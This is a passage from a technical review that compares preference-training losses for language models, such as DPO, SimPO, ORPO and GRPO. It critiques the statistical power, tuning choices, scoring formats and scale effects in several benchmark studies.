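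With scores of 3 and 1, this is $0.95+0.73-1=0.68$, so lowering both scores reduces the loss even though their order is already correct. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that removing the bias uses up capacity that the model needs for harder pairs. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard ones it has too little even to remove the bias, so they expect a gap only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

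The test used a network with one to eight hidden units that scores an answer from two numbers, one for the prompt and one for the answer's quality. The biased version added 0.9 to the quality of both answers for half of the prompts. Without the bias, all the losses ranked answers equally well. With it, the pairwise losses did better at around three hidden units, and the difference disappeared above four. Copying the quality number is enough to rank every pair correctly, but a network trained with a pointwise loss also has to learn which prompts have the bias.

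In the trained Llama 8B models, differences between prompts accounted for more of the variation in scores after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as the hypothesis predicts. Results for the 3B models were mixed.

The hypothesis is plausible, but there is no independent measure of how hard a task is for a given model. UltraFeedback is classed as too hard for the 3B model and intermediate for the 8B model mainly because the gap appeared at 8B. A short training run could produce the same trade-off even in a model with enough capacity, because gradient steps that shift scores do little to improve rankings. NVIDIA's offline runs fit the pattern, since the pointwise method KTO scored 5 to 13 points below DPO. It is unknown whether the pattern extends to online training.

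### Twenty variants on one math benchmark

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a single-author preprint, tested more variants with far less tuning. Each of 20 losses trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct five times, on pairs of answers that the model had written to GSM8K's training problems. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for a selection:

| Variant | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO |
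|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | +2.4 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | +1.7 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8 | 4.3 | −4.0 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 |

Li compared each variant with DPO, using a significance threshold of 0.0026 (0.05 divided by the 19 comparisons). Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

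The test is too weak to support this conclusion. With five runs per variant and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $2\sqrt{2/5}=1.26$ points. To be significant at the corrected threshold, an observed difference has to reach about 4.3 standard errors, or 5.4 points. A true difference would have to be about 7 points for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time. Li claims 80 percent power for differences of 1 point, but that would take about 120 runs per variant.

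The results don't rule out real gains of several points. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for ORPO runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points above DPO, though picking the best of 19 variants exaggerates its lead. ORPO and DPOP, the two highest-scoring variants, both include a term that supports the probability of the preferred answer. Other studies have found such terms useful on tasks with checkable answers.

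Another problem is that a programming error made the data shuffler ignore the random seed, so runs with different seeds could see the same training data in the same order. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with byte-identical losses in all five runs. If those runs were copies, the test counted one measurement as five. Yet Li also lists a spread of at least 0.6 points for every variant, and doesn't explain how identical training could lead to different accuracies when the evaluation always picks the most likely token.

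After fixing the error, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. SFT scored 54.4, IPO 52.2, KTO 51.2, DPO 49.1 and SimPO 38.7. The gap between IPO and DPO is about five times DPO's spread of 0.6 points, so in this setup the choice of loss seems to change the score by more than 1 point. SFT's lead is harder to interpret because SFT trained on GSM8K's own solutions, while the preference methods trained on the model's answers.

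### SimPO's settings and its reversal at 7B

SimPO's poor score probably reflects its settings. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, so a pair's weight falls to one half only when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the other's by $0.5/0.1=5$. This requires a mean token probability 148 times the other's. The settings in the *SimPO* paper, with $\beta$ between 2 and 10, required a ratio of at most 2.2.

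At $\beta=0.1$, widening the per-token gap from 0 to 1 lowers a pair's weight only from 0.62 to 0.60. Every pair therefore keeps almost the same weight, and training keeps widening the gap between answers long after the model ranks them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Li writes that the 20 variants ran at their published default settings, but the settings used for SimPO aren't its published defaults. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for both SimPO and DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for math on larger Qwen 2.5 models, the best $\beta$ was 20, and SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points. Their best $\beta$ for DPO on Qwen 7B was 0.1, so Li's shared default happened to suit DPO.

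With the same settings, SimPO ranked last at 1.5B and first at 7B, where its accuracy was 85.8 percent. Li attributes the reversal to scale. The training method also differed, since the 7B runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added weights, while the smaller models had full fine-tuning. But when Li tested this difference at 3B, it hardly affected the scores.

The reversal depends on how one scores the answers, however. Strict scoring requires the final number in a set format, while lenient scoring also accepts it elsewhere in the text:

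| Training, Qwen 2.5 7B | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

SimPO leads DPO under strict scoring, but with 1,319 test problems that lead is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the 7B runs have no genuine variation between seeds to compare it with. Under lenient scoring, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth.

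Formatting affects the 3B results even more. Before training, the model scored 10.7 percent under strict scoring and 62.9 percent under lenient scoring. DPO raised the strict score to 16.5 but lowered the lenient score to 42.9, so the model gave the correct number less often after training. Li's estimate that scale adds about 50 points therefore includes a large difference in how often the untrained models used the required format.

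The 7B models may also have received much more training than the 3B models, in which case the comparison between sizes doesn't test scale alone. A 3B run took about 12 minutes and a 7B run about 330 to 360, although the larger model has little more than twice the parameters. The shared configuration implies only 150 updates per run, which is hard to reconcile with six hours on an H100.

Even so, results on small models were a poor guide to results on larger ones in both studies, since the pairwise advantage also appeared only on the larger model of each family. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Li, Spangher and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison by number of runs, can't address this because it benchmarked its 17 algorithms at a single model size in all 3,500 runs.

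### The same method name with opposite results

ORPO came first in Li's comparison and in one column of Gorbatovski and colleagues' results, but it failed badly in a third study. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small instruction-tuned models on versions of UltraFeedback with six methods. Two of the methods are reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. The table shows MT-Bench scores with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge:

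| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 6.31 | 2.12 | 6.23 | 6.36 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 7.28 | 5.41 | 7.37 | 7.35 |

ORPO's score fell by 4.2 points on Llama and 1.9 on Qwen but barely changed on SmolLM. The other methods stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 80 grades has a standard error of 0.22, so the results don't establish a ranking among the methods other than ORPO.

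Sinha and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the models' internal activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, as a measure of how clearly the model represents the preference. KTO made the two kinds of answer easier to separate, while DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate on Llama and Qwen. But DPO's chat scores rose slightly on those two models and KTO's fell slightly, so the classifier's accuracy is not a useful guide to answer quality here.

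Some of the disagreement about ORPO arises because the studies trained with different losses under the same name:

| Study and model | SFT term | Measure | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | no, and $\beta$ tuned | LC win rate | 28.3 | 26.8 |
| The same study, earlier experiment | yes | LC win rate | 13.4 | 23.4 |
| *RainbowPO*, Llama 3 8B | yes | LC win rate | 22.9 | 38.0 |
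| Sinha and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | yes | MT-Bench | 2.12 | 6.45 |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | yes | GSM8K | 53.9 | 49.8 |

ORPO, which includes an SFT term, did worse than DPO in all three chat comparisons but better on math. This matches the earlier finding that SFT terms tend to help with verified solutions and hurt in open-ended chat. But imitating UltraFeedback's answers wouldn't by itself lower a model's MT-Bench score to 2.12, so a training failure on Llama 3.2 is more likely. One set of results from one configuration can't show that the loss caused the failure.

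The starting model can also change the ranking. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on Mistral 7B. After an SFT stage, IPO and DPO were about equal on math problems, at 31.3 and 30.6 percent. Without that stage, IPO scored 19.9 percent and DPO 36.0 percent. The study used a fixed $\beta$, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, so IPO's low score may be due to a value that did not suit the pretrained model. Li notes that the study also had no repeated runs.

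### Why the gains in the original papers are larger

Researchers who introduce a variant have more reason to tune it than the baseline. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.1 for math on Qwen 7B and 0.05 for summaries. For chat, it was 0.01 on Llama 3B, 0.005 on Mistral and 0.003 on Llama 8B. No fixed value is therefore a fair baseline across these tasks. *SimPO* tuned $\beta$ for DPO, but only between 0.01 and 0.1, which excludes the best values for the two larger chat models, Mistral and Llama 8B.

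Tülu 3's comparison of losses is similarly uneven, with six runs for length-normalized DPO and only one for plain DPO. The normalized loss's 2.1-point lead might disappear if both losses were tuned equally.

Better tuning may not account for all of the difference. SimPO beat DPO by 10 points of LC win rate in *RainbowPO*'s one-epoch comparison, which used an instruction-tuned model's own answers. It won by less than 1 point on Llama 8B in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study, which used UltraFeedback's answers from other models. The data source could explain this gap, but NVIDIA's study makes that less likely because it also trained on the model's own answers and found only a 1-point difference at 8B. However, NVIDIA used a different judge.

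The measured difference between methods depends heavily on the benchmark. In Li's runs at 1.5B parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a harder benchmark. With 5,000 problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the MATH results don't distinguish the methods. On three tests of general reasoning, the gap was 0.47 points. Li infers that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. A paper that reports a variant's gain on one benchmark close to the training data will therefore tend to show a larger gain than other benchmarks would.

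### DPO and reinforcement learning

Since 2024, researchers have debated whether DPO can replace reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, and Ivison and colleagues separated the effects of data, training procedure and loss in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Li points out that each covered only two or three algorithms.

Li's main evidence for reinforcement learning comes from a token-level form of GRPO, which samples four answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. On GSM8K, it scored 58.0 percent at 1.5B, compared with 49.1 for DPO. At 0.5B it scored 32.5, compared with 34.0 for DPO, perhaps because the smaller model produced too few correct answers to learn from. Li reports no reinforcement learning runs at 3B or 7B.

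GRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO at 1.5B is well beyond the variation between seeds, but it can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because GRPO also trained on newly sampled answers and used about 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO. A fairer comparison would run DPO on newly sampled pairs with the same compute. Li lists a variant called online DPO, which scored 48.4, but it probably didn't generate new answers during training, since the variant runs took only 14 to 27 minutes each, compared with 84 for GRPO.

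The details of the reinforcement learning loss also made a large difference. A version that applies its correction to whole answers instead of individual tokens reached 39.6 percent with the 1.5B model, well below DPO, and a third version collapsed to 5.2 percent. On MATH, the successful version scored 26.6 percent and DPO 26.5 percent, so its advantage on GSM8K didn't carry over to this harder benchmark.

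For general chat, Sinha and colleagues found no clear difference between DPO and either PPO or GRPO, which both scored within 0.25 points of DPO on MT-Bench for all three models. In NVIDIA's 8B runs, the online algorithm RLOO did better than offline DPO when the true judge scored the new answers, but worse when a learned reward model scored them. The case for reinforcement learning is therefore strongest when a program can check the answers. When the reward must come from a learned model, DPO on good pairs can give better results with less compute.
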